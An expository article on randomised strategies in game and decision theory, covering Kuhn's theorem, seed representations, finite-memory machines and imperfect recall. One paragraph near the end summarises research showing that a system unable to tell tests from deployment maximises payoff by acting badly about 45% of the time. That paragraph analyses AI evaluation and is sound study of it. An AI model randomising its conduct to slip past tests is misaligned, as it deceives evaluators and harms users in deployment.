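# Randomised policies in decision theory: formal definitions and everyday meanings

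## What does it mean to say that an agent randomises?

In decision theory and game theory, an agent randomises when chance determines part of what it does. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Game theorists have long worked with random choice because an opponent can often exploit a player whose moves are predictable. Statisticians, control engineers and computer scientists also use the idea, including researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

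A policy, which game theorists more often call a strategy, is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it could face. A policy can be called random whether chance enters once, before the agent has done anything, or afresh at every decision, and the two can produce quite different behaviour.

Suppose an agent has to choose Left or Right on Monday and again on Tuesday. It could toss a fair coin on Sunday night and go Left on both days after heads, Right on both days after tails. Only two sequences are then possible, Left-Left (LL) and Right-Right (RR), with probability 1/2 each. Or it could toss the coin each morning and choose according to that morning's toss. Four sequences are then possible, LL, LR, RL and RR, with probability 1/4 each. Someone who watched many such agents only on Mondays, or only on Tuesdays, could not tell the two methods apart, since Left comes up half the time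 on each day under both. The methods differ only in the correlation between the two days' choices.

### Pure, mixed, behaviour and general strategies

An action is one of the options open to the agent at a decision, here Left or Right. A history is the record of what has happened up to that decision. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes it as the list of all states visited and actions taken so far, ending in the current state. (A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves from state to state, and its latest action and the current state fix the odds for the next one.)

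Agents do not always see the whole history. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. If the agent in the example still knows on Tuesday what it did on Monday, it has three information sets: Monday, Tuesday after Left, and Tuesday after Right. If it has forgotten, it has only two: Monday and Tuesday. An agent that never forgets what it once knew or did has perfect recall. Perfect recall does not require perfect information, as *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) points out. For example, a card player who cannot see the other hands can still remember everything she saw and every card she played.

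A pure policy fixes one action for each information set. The forgetful agent has 2 × 2 = 4 of them and the agent that remembers has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One of the eight is "Left on Monday; on Tuesday, Left if Monday was Left and Right if Monday was Right". The definition requires the last clause even though it never applies, because an agent with this policy never goes Right on Monday. Leyton-Brown and Wright stress in their lecture slides, *Game Theoretic Analysis*, that a pure strategy assigns an action to every choice node, even those that play will never reach. Changing the last clause gives a different policy with the same results. Main and Randour call two policies outcome-equivalent if they give every course of events the same probability, whatever the other players do.

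There are two basic ways to add chance to this. Write $I$ for the agent's information sets, $A$ for its actions, and $\Delta(X)$ for the set of all probability distributions over the members of $X$. The types are then:

- pure policy: $I \to A$
- mixed strategy: $\Delta(I \to A)$
- behaviour strategy: $I \to \Delta(A)$
- general strategy: $\Delta(I \to \Delta(A))$

Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, set out the same four types, with sequences of observations in place of information sets. The types differ in where the $\Delta$ appears. A mixed strategy is a distribution over functions, so the agent draws a complete pure policy once and follows it to the end without randomising again. A behaviour strategy is a function whose values are distributions over actions, and the agent makes a separate, independent draw each time it has to act.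 Thompson, in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, an early research memorandum, credits the notion to Harold Kuhn and describes the contrast in much the same way, as randomising over the alternatives at each move or over pure strategies for entire plays.

For the forgetful agent, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of the four pure policies. These add up to 1, so the agent has three numbers to choose. The Sunday coin puts 1/2 on "Left, Left" and 1/2 on "Right, Right". A behaviour strategy consists of two numbers, the probability $p$ of Left on Monday and the probability $q$ of Left on Tuesday. The draws are independent, so "Left, Left" has probability $pq$, "Left, Right" has probability $p(1-q)$, and so on. The morning coin sets both $p$ and $q$ to 1/2.

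A general strategy randomises both beforehand and at each decision. Suppose the Sunday toss selects one of two bent coins, which land Left with probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and the agent then tosses the selected coin each morning. LL now has probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, and RR has the same probability. LR and RL each have probability 0.09.

| Policy | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
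| One toss fixes both days (mixed) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A fresh toss each day (behaviour) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One toss picks a bent coin, then a fresh toss each day (general) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Under all three, the probability of Left on any one day is 1/2.

Cristau and colleagues give two examples of these types from ordinary software. The procedure by which a computer gives itself an address on an IPv6 network is a mixed strategy, because it uses randomness only at the beginning, to generate the address. The secure shell protocol (ssh), which encrypts remote logins, is a general strategy, because it has to generate a new random key every hour or every gigabyte.

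Whether the differences in the table matter to the agent depends on what it wants. A utility function gives each course of events a number, higher for those the agent likes better, and the expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_z P_\pi(z)\,u(z),$$

where $z$ runs over the courses of events and $P_\pi(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the policy $\pi$. Let the agent score 1 if its two choices match and 0 if they do not. The mixed strategy in the table then has expected utility 1, the behaviour strategy 0.5 and the general strategy 0.82. If the agent instead scores one point for every day on which it goes Left, all three are worth exactly 1. It would be wrong, though, to conclude from the first of these sums that behaviour strategies cannot match the Sunday coin. An agent that remembers Monday can do it, and Kuhn's theorem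 gives the general condition.

### Writing the draw as a seed

Authors often describe a mixed strategy in another way, as a policy that "conditions on an initial random draw". The result of that draw is the seed, and the policy becomes an ordinary function with two inputs, the seed and the agent's information:

$$a = \pi(\omega, i),$$

with $\omega$ for the seed, $i$ for the information set and $a$ for the action. For the Sunday coin, $\pi(\text{heads}, i)$ is Left and $\pi(\text{tails}, i)$ is Right, on both days.

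This is equivalent to a distribution over pure policies, at least when the number of pure policies is finite. To turn a distribution into a seed, we list the pure policies $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n$ and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, each as long as the probability of the corresponding policy. The seed is a number drawn uniformly from the interval, and at every information set the agent follows the policy whose piece contains that number. The action at $i$ then depends only on the seed and $i$. Conversely, each fixed seed gives a function from information sets to actions, which is a pure policy, so a distribution over seeds gives a distribution over pure policies.

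"Conditioning" therefore involves no second random draw. On Tuesday the agent looks up the result of Sunday's toss, just as it would look up the weather. This also fits the word's meaning in probability theory, because the agent's behaviour, conditional on the seed, has no randomness of its own.

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) builds on work by the game theorist Robert Aumann and puts all the types into seed form. It gives every decision its own random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. Under a pure strategy, the actions don't depend on these numbers. Under a behaviour strategy, each action may depend only on its own number, and under a mixed strategy, each action may depend on all of them. In the two-day case, the numbers are $u_M$ for Monday and $u_T$ for Tuesday. An agent with the morning coin goes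 Left on Monday if $u_M$ is below 1/2 and Left on Tuesday if $u_T$ is below 1/2. An agent with the Sunday coin uses only $u_M$ on both days.

In this notation, behaviour strategies are a special case of mixed strategies in which the agent makes all its draws in advance and, at each decision, reads only the draw for that decision. This works only if the agent meets each information set at most once in any course of events, a condition that Kuhn built into his definition of an information set. An agent that can pass through the same information set twice without knowing it would read the same number both times, so the construction fails.

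### One word in several fields

People use "randomised" inconsistently for these types, which causes trouble. In their course slides *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe "two meaningfully different kinds of randomized strategies", so in game theory the word covers both. Statisticians use it for the mixed type. *Finding Optimal Cancer Treatment using Markov Decision Process to Improve Overall Health* (2020) defines a non-randomised decision rule as a function from the data to an action and a randomised rule as a probability distribution over such functions, then considers only non-randomised rules. In verification, where computer scientists prove that a system meets its specification, Cristau and colleagues report that "randomised strategy" usually means a behaviour strategy instead, which is a function from the history to a distribution over actions.

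Reinforcement learning mostly follows the second habit, and even builds it into the definition of "policy". Grand-Clément defines a policy in general as a map from finite histories to distributions over actions, then picks out narrower classes, including stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, and stationary deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the same general type "stochastic agents". In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), policies depend only on the state, and a policy is randomised if it is not deterministic, so one state in which two actions have positive probability is enough.

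A definition of this kind does not include a seed. Tuesday's odds may depend on Monday's action, because the history includes that action, but they cannot depend on a coin that the history leaves out. A stationary policy cannot use even Monday's action. If both days count as the same state, a randomised stationary policy has to sample again on Tuesday with Monday's odds, and no choice of odds will yield LL half the time and RR the other half. Grand-Clément worries about how to explain this repeated sampling to practitioners in a medical application, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments, because it leaves part of the decision to a random-number generator.

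The same field also has methods that draw a whole policy at once. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes posterior sampling, in which the learner begins each episode (one run through the task) by drawing a single model of the environment from its current beliefs. It then works out the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends. If a learner is unsure whether Left or Right gives more reward, and treats the two days as one episode, it would draw one hypothesis on Sunday and go the same way on both days. Within an episode this is a mixed strategy, although the text groups it with "randomized algorithms" and gives it no special name.

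A third usage lies between the other two. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) lets a randomised policy choose its action from the history and all the random numbers drawn so far. Such a policy can carry a seed forward, for example by using Monday's number in Tuesday's choice. But the paper also applies "randomised" to narrower classes of policy, where the only random number the choice can use is the current one. Because the word covers all these classes, the only safe way to tell which is meant is to check the type signature or, if none is given, to look for a sentence saying when the draw takes place.

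### What people mean by a random agent

Outside the technical literature "a random agent" has several further readings, and they come apart from the definitions and from each other.

The everyday meaning closest to the formal one is that the agent tosses a coin. In *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, Aumann (1974) describes a mixed strategy as using a random device to select a pure strategy. He remarks that writers have usually taken the device to be a coin, a roulette wheel or something similar, with probabilities that everyone agrees on. However, saying that the agent tosses a coin doesn't specify how often it does so.

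Randomising in the formal sense also differs from behaving erratically, with no visible pattern, which is another way to read the word. If the example ran for a year instead of two days, the agent with the Sunday coin would go the same way 365 times in a row, even though its policy is random. An agent that goes Left whenever the next digit of pi is even looks erratic but follows a pure policy.

People also say that an agent chooses at random when they mean that it does not care which option it takes. That is a claim about preferences, and an indifferent agent may still go Left every day out of habit. Tossing a coin does not show indifference either. Cristau and colleagues observe that every pure strategy in rock-paper-scissors loses to the right reply. A player who badly wants to win therefore has a reason to randomise.

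Lastly, "random" can mean unpredictable to us, in which case it describes the observer. Someone who does not know the digits-of-pi rule may reasonably give Left a probability of 1/2 each day. Models of behaviour often contain such probabilities. In imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recommends a policy with random actions as a useful model of the expert's variable behaviour, but a good fit would not prove that the expert draws lots. Conversely, someone who saw the Sunday toss can predict both days with certainty. Game theorists disagree about whether the probabilities in a mixed strategy represent a device the agent uses or what others believe about the agent.

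### What the definitions leave open

Even a precise definition of the policy leaves out some facts about the random draw, such as when it happens. It can happen at the start or at each action, but there are other possibilities. Main and Randour study strategies that run on a machine with a limited number of memory states. The machine's initial state, its choice of action and its memory updates can each be random, and the range of behaviour it can produce depends on which of them are.

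It also matters who sees the result, because an opponent who sees how the Sunday coin landed faces a pure policy. Cristau and colleagues describe the initial draw of a mixed strategy as a source of hidden information, which the player can use later to coordinate its moves.

The agent must also still have the seed when it needs it. If it forgets on Monday night both what it did and how the coin landed, it cannot carry out the Sunday plan. Standard definitions let it keep the seed even when its information sets give it no memory of Monday's action, so it can infer that action from the coin. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* treats this as a general feature of games without perfect recall, where strategies can contain information beyond what the information sets describe, and mixed strategies can contain a type of this information that behaviour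 strategies cannot. Whether to let a forgetful agent keep the seed is a modelling choice, and authors do not always state which option they have chosen.

Agents can also share a random draw. If two agents each toss their own fair coin to choose between Left and Right, they go the same way half the time. If both follow a single toss, they go the same way every time, though each still goes Left with probability 1/2.

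## When does one draw at the start equal a draw at every step?

An agent that remembers Monday can reproduce the Sunday coin's probabilities by tossing a fair coin on Monday morning instead, acting on the result, and repeating that action on Tuesday. LL and RR then each have probability 1/2, and the other two sequences never occur. Harold Kuhn proved in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953) that in every finite game where the agent has perfect recall, draws at each step can replace a draw at the start.

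*Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) states the result for one player at a time. If a player has perfect recall, each of that player's mixed strategies has an equivalent behaviour strategy, and vice versa. This holds whether or not the other players have perfect recall.

"Equivalent" here means outcome-equivalent, which is a strict standard. The Sunday coin and the morning coin fail it, even though they match in how often the agent goes Left on each day (their occupancy measures are the same). Two strategies that meet the standard have the same expected utility under every utility function, because expected utility depends on the policy only through the probabilities of the courses of events. Main and Randour chose outcome-equivalence because it lets them compare strategies without knowing the player's goal.

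### From a draw at every step to one draw at the start

Write $\beta(a \mid i)$ for the probability with which a behaviour strategy takes action $a$ at information set $i$. To build the equivalent mixed strategy, we multiply across all the information sets. The probability of drawing the pure policy $f$ is

$$\mu(f) = \prod_{i \in I} \beta(f(i) \mid i).$$

In practical terms, the agent makes every toss in advance, and the completed list of results is the pure policy that it follows.

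In the morning coin example, an agent that remembers Monday has three information sets, with probability 1/2 for Left at each, so each of the eight pure policies has probability 1/8. Two of the eight produce LL, because such a policy must assign Left to Monday and to Tuesday after Left, but can assign either action to Tuesday after Right. LL therefore has probability 2/8 = 1/4, the same as when the agent tosses the coin each morning.

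If a policy tosses a coin on Monday and copies the result on Tuesday, the product is zero for six of the eight pure policies. The other two, "Left on Monday, then copy Monday" and "Right on Monday, then copy Monday", each have probability 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2.

The construction doesn't require a good memory, so the forgetful agent, with its two information sets and probabilities $p$ and $q$, can use it too. It fails only for an agent that can meet the same information set twice in one course of events, such as the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell whether he has already passed an exit. Kuhn ruled such cases out, so this half of the theorem always holds in his framework. Thompson credits the proof of this half to Dalkey.

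### From one draw at the start to a draw at every step

The reverse construction uses conditional probabilities. Say that a pure policy *allows* an information set if following it can bring the agent there, given suitable moves by the other players and by chance. If the mixed strategy draws policy $f$ with probability $\mu(f)$, the equivalent behaviour strategy is

$$\beta(a \mid i) = \frac{\mu\{f : f \text{ allows } i \text{ and } f(i) = a\}}{\mu\{f : f \text{ allows } i\}}.$$

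At each information set, the agent considers only the pure policies that could have brought it there and calculates what share of them, weighted by probability, would now take action $a$. A spectator who had watched the agent's behaviour up to that point, and who knew the odds of the original draw but not its result, would give $a$ the same probability. The calculation is short for the Sunday coin because only two pure policies have positive probability.

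| Information set | Policies drawn on Sunday that allow it | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Left, Left" and "Right, Right" | 1/2 |
| Tuesday after Left | "Left, Left" | 1 |
| Tuesday after Right | "Right, Right" | 0 |

The result is a fair toss on Monday and a copy of Monday's action on Tuesday.

The same formula works for general strategies. The agent described earlier selects one of two bent coins on Sunday, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 of landing Left, and tosses the selected coin each morning. Left has probability 0.5 on Monday, and Left on both Monday and Tuesday has probability 0.41, so the probability of Left on Tuesday after Left on Monday is 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. We can check this using the probability of each coin. After one Left, the chance that the agent has the 0.9 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the chance of a second Left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent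 that uses neither bent coin, but tosses a fair coin on Monday and then repeats Monday's action with probability 0.82, is therefore outcome-equivalent to the first agent.

To see why the construction works in general, fix a course of events in which the agent makes $n$ decisions. Let $F_k$ be the set of pure policies that would take its first $k$ actions, so that $F_0$ contains all of them and $\mu(F_0) = 1$. The behaviour strategy takes these actions one after the other with probability

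$$\frac{\mu(F_1)}{\mu(F_0)} \times \frac{\mu(F_2)}{\mu(F_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{\mu(F_n)}{\mu(F_{n-1})} = \mu(F_n).$$

Everything cancels except the last numerator, which is the probability that the original draw selected a policy that takes all $n$ actions. Chance moves and the other players' moves contribute the same factors under both strategies, so they don't affect the equality.

The cancellation relies on perfect recall. Each denominator has to equal the numerator before it, so the policies that allow the next information set must be exactly those that take the actions so far. This holds if the agent can tell from the information set everything it did earlier. It fails for the forgetful agent, because all four of its pure policies allow the single information set "Tuesday". The formula then gives Left a probability of 1/2 on Tuesday, whatever happened on Monday, and so replaces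 the Sunday coin with the morning coin.

A step-by-step policy can reproduce the Sunday coin only if Tuesday's odds depend on Monday's action. If they don't, and the agent plays L with probability $p$ on Monday and $q$ on Tuesday, then LR has probability $p(1-q)$. The coin can produce LL or RR but never LR, so this probability must be zero, which requires $p = 0$ or $q = 1$. But with $p = 0$ the agent never produces LL, and with $q = 1$ it never produces RR.

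Cristau and colleagues describe a game in which a player does much worse by drawing at every step than by drawing in advance. The player, Eve, sees neither the state of the game nor her own past actions, and she can lose by changing her action at the wrong time. Her opponent, Adam, moves at the same time as she does. Eve can reach her target with probability 1 by using a mixed strategy that groups her moves into pairs. Before the game starts, she makes a separate fair draw for each pair to choose the action she will play in both moves. With a behaviour strategy, the probability of each action can depend only on how many moves she has made. Adam can then limit her probability of reaching the target to 1/2, or her probability of reaching it infinitely often to 0.

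Under perfect recall, a behaviour strategy takes far fewer numbers to specify than a mixed strategy. An agent that chooses between two actions each day for five days, and remembers all its actions, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 information sets. A behaviour strategy therefore consists of 31 numbers, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of the $2^{31}$ (over two billion) pure policies. Thompson reports that in a number of cases it is considerably easier to solve a game in behaviour strategies first and then derive the mixed solution.

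### The converse

Kuhn's theorem also has a converse, which states that if every mixed strategy of a player has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the player must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, credit Kuhn's 1953 paper with both directions and remark that the major textbooks, and even Kuhn's own 2002 lecture notes, prove only one. Thompson, however, in his memorandum dated January 1952, credits Kuhn with proving that perfect recall is sufficient and presents the proof that it is necessary as his own.

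Thompson's argument generalises the one about $p$ and $q$. Where perfect recall fails, he finds two pure strategies that lead to different outcomes through a single information set, and he mixes them half and half. A behaviour strategy that gives both outcomes positive probability must also give positive probability to a third, in which the player begins as in one pure strategy and ends as in the other. The mixture never produces that outcome. In the two-day case, the first two outcomes are LL and RR, and the third is LR. Thompson has to assume that a player always has at least two options whenever they move, because forgetting makes no difference when there is only one option.

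The converse implies that if a player lacks perfect recall, some of their mixed strategies have no equivalent behaviour strategy. This need not make the player worse off in a given game. Thompson also studied a weaker requirement: that, whatever the payoffs, behaviour strategies guarantee every coalition of players as much as mixed strategies do. Perfect recall is sufficient but not necessary for this.

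Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to games in which players may be unaware of some possibilities, meaning that they have no conception of them. With perfect recall, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided that players don't invent false pasts to explain how they got where they are. The converse fails unless each player's awareness stays constant along every path of play.

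### Aumann's definition for infinite games

Kuhn worked with finite games, where a distribution over pure policies is a list of probabilities. Robert Aumann extended the theorem to infinite games in *Mixed and Behavior Strategies in Infinite Extensive Games* (1964), but had to change the definition of a mixed strategy to do so.

Heymann and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example in which one player offers a share of some good, any number between 0 and 1, and the responder accepts or rejects it. The responder has a separate information set for every possible offer, so a pure policy amounts to the set of numbers the responder would accept. A mixed strategy in the old sense would be a probability distribution over such sets of numbers.

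With infinitely many possibilities, it is generally impossible to give every collection of them a probability. Mathematicians first specify which collections count as events, a choice called a measurable structure, and assign probabilities only to those. Heymann and colleagues already restrict pure policies in this way, ruling out acceptance sets so irregular that a random offer would have no well-defined probability of falling inside them. Mixed strategies also require a measurable structure on the set of policies. It must ensure that the event "the responder accepts" has a probability when both the offer and the responder's policy are random, since otherwise expected utility is undefined.

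Aumann's *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* (1961) showed that no structure on the set of all measurable policies meets this demand in cases like this one. The lecture notes *From random Borel functions to random closed sets* summarise the same obstacle by stating that a random measurable set is not a random member of the family of measurable sets.

The solution was to assign probabilities to the draw instead of to collections of policies. Aumann defines a mixed strategy as a function that is jointly measurable in two inputs, a random number $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and the player's information. This definition uses the seed notation $a = \pi(\omega, i)$ from the previous section. For example, the responder could draw $\omega$ uniformly and accept every offer of at least $\omega$. An offer of 0.3 then has a 30% chance of acceptance, and an offer of 0.8 has an 80% chance. If the offer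 is itself random, its chance of acceptance is still well defined.

The problem comes from a continuum of possible observations, not from infinite length alone. If the agent goes Left or Right every day for ever, it has infinitely many pure policies but only countably many information sets, and the standard way of assigning probabilities to infinite sequences of coin tosses is enough. A continuum of observations also affects the first construction, because one can't multiply probabilities across a continuum of information sets. Using a seed makes that multiplication unnecessary. The responder in the example uses one number for all possible offers, which is harmless because only one offer will arrive.

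Heymann and colleagues use this kind of definition to prove both Kuhn's theorem and its converse for games with continuous action sets. Milchtaich, a game theorist at Bar-Ilan University, objects to fixing a measurable structure in advance when the set of actions is infinite. He instead specifies each mixed strategy with its own family of events.

### Machines with finite memory

Kuhn's theorem also sets no limit on memory. The behaviour strategy that replaces a mixed strategy may depend on the entire history, however long, and the mixed strategy that replaces a behaviour strategy may have to choose among infinitely many pure policies. A physical machine can do neither. Main and Randour worked out how much of the equivalence still holds when a strategy must run on a machine with finitely many memory states.

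Such a machine begins in some memory state. It selects each action based on its memory state and the current state of the game, and it updates its memory after every move in the game. Main and Randour label each type of machine with three letters, for initialisation, actions and updates in that order, using R for random and D for deterministic. An RDD machine is the finite-memory counterpart of a mixed strategy, since its initial draw selects one of finitely many deterministic machines. A DRD machine corresponds to a behaviour strategy. An RRD machine draws at the start and again at each action, so it corresponds to a general strategy.

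The three letters allow eight combinations, which form six distinct classes.

| Where chance enters | Label | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | DDD | Weakest |
| Initialisation | RDD | Stronger than DDD |
| Action | DRD | Stronger than RDD |
| Initialisation and action | RRD | Stronger than DRD |
| Update | DDR | Stronger than DDD; incomparable with RDD, DRD and RRD |
| Update and at least one other | RDR, DRR, RRR | Equal to one another and stronger than all the rest |

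One class is stronger than another if it can match every strategy in the other, up to outcome-equivalence, and also has strategies that the other cannot match. Two classes are incomparable if each has strategies that the other cannot match. Main and Randour prove all the differences in the simplest possible setting, where a single player chooses between two actions forever and the state of the game never changes. This is the Left-Right example without a last day.

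Mixed and behaviour strategies are no longer equivalent in this setting. A DRD machine can still imitate any RDD machine, using an adaptation of the quotient above. It tracks which deterministic machines are consistent with the play so far and sets its probabilities accordingly. This can take a lot of memory, because any non-empty subset of those machines might remain consistent. Main and Randour construct games in which an RDD machine with $n$ memory states has no equivalent DRD machine with fewer than $2^n - 1$ states, which is more than a million for $n = 20$.

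In the other direction, an RDD machine cannot always imitate a DRD machine. A DRD machine with a single memory state can toss a fair coin every day for ever. Any particular sequence of $k$ actions then has probability $1/2^k$, so any particular infinite sequence has probability zero. An RDD machine makes one draw among finitely many deterministic machines, each of which can produce only one infinite sequence in this setting. At least one sequence must therefore have positive probability, so the two strategies cannot be equivalent. Kuhn's construction avoids this by spreading the initial draw over infinitely many pure policies, most of which no finite machine could follow, since a deterministic machine with finitely many memory states eventually repeats itself. If the number of days is fixed, one draw is enough, and a week of coin tosses needs a draw among 128 sequences.

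Randomising at the start as well as at each action makes more behaviours possible for a machine with finite memory. Suppose the agent tosses a coin on the first day to decide whether to always go Right or to toss a fair coin each day from then on. The probability that it never goes Left is 1/2. Yet an observer who has seen only Right can never rule out Left on the next day. The probability of Left is 1/4 on the first day, 1/6 after one Right, 1/10 after two, and 1/2050 after ten. A DRD machine cannot behave like this. It has finitely many memory states, so if Left always has positive probability, that probability never falls below a fixed minimum, and the machine will eventually go Left with probability 1.

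Cristau and colleagues give a game in which a player needs such a strategy. Adam is hiding, and Eve has one snowball. Adam loses if Eve throws at the moment he runs, or if he never runs and she never throws. Eve wants to prevent Adam from winning with probability 1. She can do so with two memory states, by deciding at random at the start either never to throw or to throw with probability 1/2 in each round. A behaviour strategy that achieves this must let the probability of a throw shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, which requires infinite memory. A mixed strategy with finite memory cannot achieve it, because each deterministic machine it can draw either throws within a fixed number of rounds or never throws, so Adam only has to wait long enough before he runs.

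Random updates and a random start are not interchangeable. A DDR machine always takes the same first action in a given state, whereas an RDD machine can randomise it. But a DDR machine can make new hidden draws during play. Main and Randour describe a strategy that goes Right on the first day and then draws its next memory state at random. In one state it will go Right for ever, and in the other it will toss a coin each day until it goes Left. After going Left, it starts again from the beginning, with a new draw. An RRD machine can make a hidden draw only once, at the start. Given the actions so far, it could be in any of a finite set of memory states, and with deterministic updates this set can never grow. To imitate the strategy, after each Left it would need a possible memory state that rules out ever going Left again, and the next Left would eliminate that state. After enough Lefts, too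 few possible states would remain to continue.

A machine with random updates and either of the other two kinds of randomness is as powerful as an RRR machine, which has all three. Random initialisation can be removed by adding one memory state and making the equivalent draws during the first move. Random actions can be removed instead, because the machine can draw its next action when it updates its memory and then play that action on the next move.

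All these results assume that players can see actions, including their own. Under that assumption, Main and Randour extend the results to games with imperfect information and to games with more than two players. They warn that the relations between the classes change drastically without it.

### What equivalence does not preserve

Suppose a friend asks the agent on Sunday night where it will go on Tuesday. If the agent has already tossed its coin that day, it can give a definite answer. If it plans to toss on Monday and copy the result on Tuesday, it can only say that the odds are even, although the two policies are outcome-equivalent. Cristau and colleagues observe that a player with a behaviour strategy doesn't know in advance what she will do next.

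Outcome-equivalence does not capture this difference because it depends only on actions and chance moves, not on what the agent could have told someone. If the friend's question were part of the game, the game would be different, and the agent's answer would be an action in it. Kuhn's theorem would apply to that game too. Under the equivalent behaviour strategy, the agent would toss a coin when answering and then keep to the answer on both days.

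Equivalent policies can also differ in situations that they never reach, such as Tuesday after Right for an agent that always goes Left on Monday. Main and Randour prove that two strategies, written as functions from histories to odds, are outcome-equivalent exactly when they prescribe the same odds after every history that can occur under one of them. Similarly, the denominator of the quotient above is zero at an information set that no policy in the draw allows, so we can choose any odds there.

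With a mixed strategy, whether a situation can arise also depends on the result of the draw. Thompson shows that equivalent behaviour strategies can differ only at information sets that play never reaches, while equivalent mixed strategies can also differ at sets that play does reach. The Sunday coin selects either "Left on both days, whatever happens" or "Right on both days, whatever happens". If we use the two constructions to convert this into a behaviour strategy and back, we get a draw between "Left on Monday, then copy Monday" and "Right on Monday, then copy Monday". The two mixed strategies are outcome-equivalent, and under both, Tuesday after Right comes up half the time.

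Suppose the coin lands heads, which means Left, but the agent goes Right on Monday by mistake. The agent returns to Left on Tuesday if it is following the original strategy, but copies the mistake and goes Right again if it is following the converted one.

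## What changes when the agent forgets?

Kuhn's theorem assumes perfect recall, which an agent can lack in two ways. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) calls an agent forgetful if it has lost an earlier observation or the result of an earlier decision, as when it forgets Monday's action but still knows that today is Tuesday. It calls an agent absent-minded if it cannot remember whether it has made a decision at all, like a driver who cannot tell whether he has already passed a junction. A draw at every step can do better than any draw at the start if the agent is absent-minded, but it can do worse than a draw at the start if the agent is forgetful.

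### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced a driver who sits in a bar late at night, planning his way home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

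Both junctions therefore belong to one information set, and the driver has only two pure policies. "Exit" is worth 0 and "continue" is worth 1. Neither gets him home, because that requires continuing at the first junction and exiting at the second.

A draw at the start doesn't help, because if he tosses a coin in the bar to choose between the two policies, he still does the same thing at both junctions. When the probability of "continue" is $m$, his expected payoff is $m \times 1 + (1-m) \times 0 = m$, which is never more than 1.

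Suppose instead that he makes a fresh draw at each junction and continues with probability $p$. He exits at the first junction with probability $1-p$, gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so

$$EU(p) = 0 \cdot (1-p) + 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $4 - 6p$, which is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Even a fair coin tossed at each junction gives 1.25, which is more than any mixed strategy gives. The driver can't match this by tossing in advance, because he would use the same toss at both junctions.

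Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a general result that they credit to Isbell (1957). Unless an agent is absent-minded, some pure policy is at least as good as any given behaviour strategy. Suppose the agent's probabilities are fixed everywhere except at one information set. If the agent can pass through that set only once, its probabilities there enter the probability of each course of events at most once. Expected utility is then linear in those probabilities, so the agent can maximise it by taking one action for certain. Repeating this for every information set gives a pure policy. The absent-minded driver can pass through the same set twice, so expected utility includes a $p^2$ term and can peak at a value of $p$ between 0 and 1.

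Conversely, if an agent is absent-minded, some payoffs always make randomising strictly better. Such an agent can pass through the same information set twice and act differently each time. If one course of events in which this happens is worth 1 and every other is worth 0, a pure policy always earns 0, because it takes the same action on both visits. A behaviour strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes earns 1.

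If the agent can reach the same decision point more times, its expected payoff can include higher powers of its choice probabilities. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three junctions, where exiting at the third is worth 10, exiting earlier is worth 0, and passing all three is worth 1. If the agent continues with probability $c$ at each junction, its expected payoff is $10c^2(1-c) + c^3$. This peaks at about 1.83, when $c = 20/27$, while the better pure policy, always continuing, is worth 1.

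The same paper applies the idea to tests of AI systems in simulation, which are effective only if the system cannot tell a test from real use and does not remember earlier tests. In one example, a system gets 10 for a bad action in real use and 1 for a good one, but nothing if it acts badly in a test. Suppose there is a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the system passes, a second with the same probability. If the system acts well with probability $g$ whenever it has to act, its expected payoff is

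$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{25}g + \tfrac{16}{25}g^2\right)(10 - 9g).$$

Always acting badly is worth 2 and always acting well is worth 1. The best policy is to act well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43.

### The forgetful two-day game

In this version of the two-day example, the agent has forgotten Monday's choice by Tuesday. An opponent who sees neither choice has to guess a side. The agent scores 1 if it chooses the same side on both days and the opponent guesses the other side. Otherwise it scores 0.

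With the Sunday coin, the agent plays LL or RR with probability 1/2 each. Any guess the opponent makes is wrong half the time, so the agent's expected score is 1/2. No strategy can guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses by tossing a fair coin is right half the time against any matching pair.

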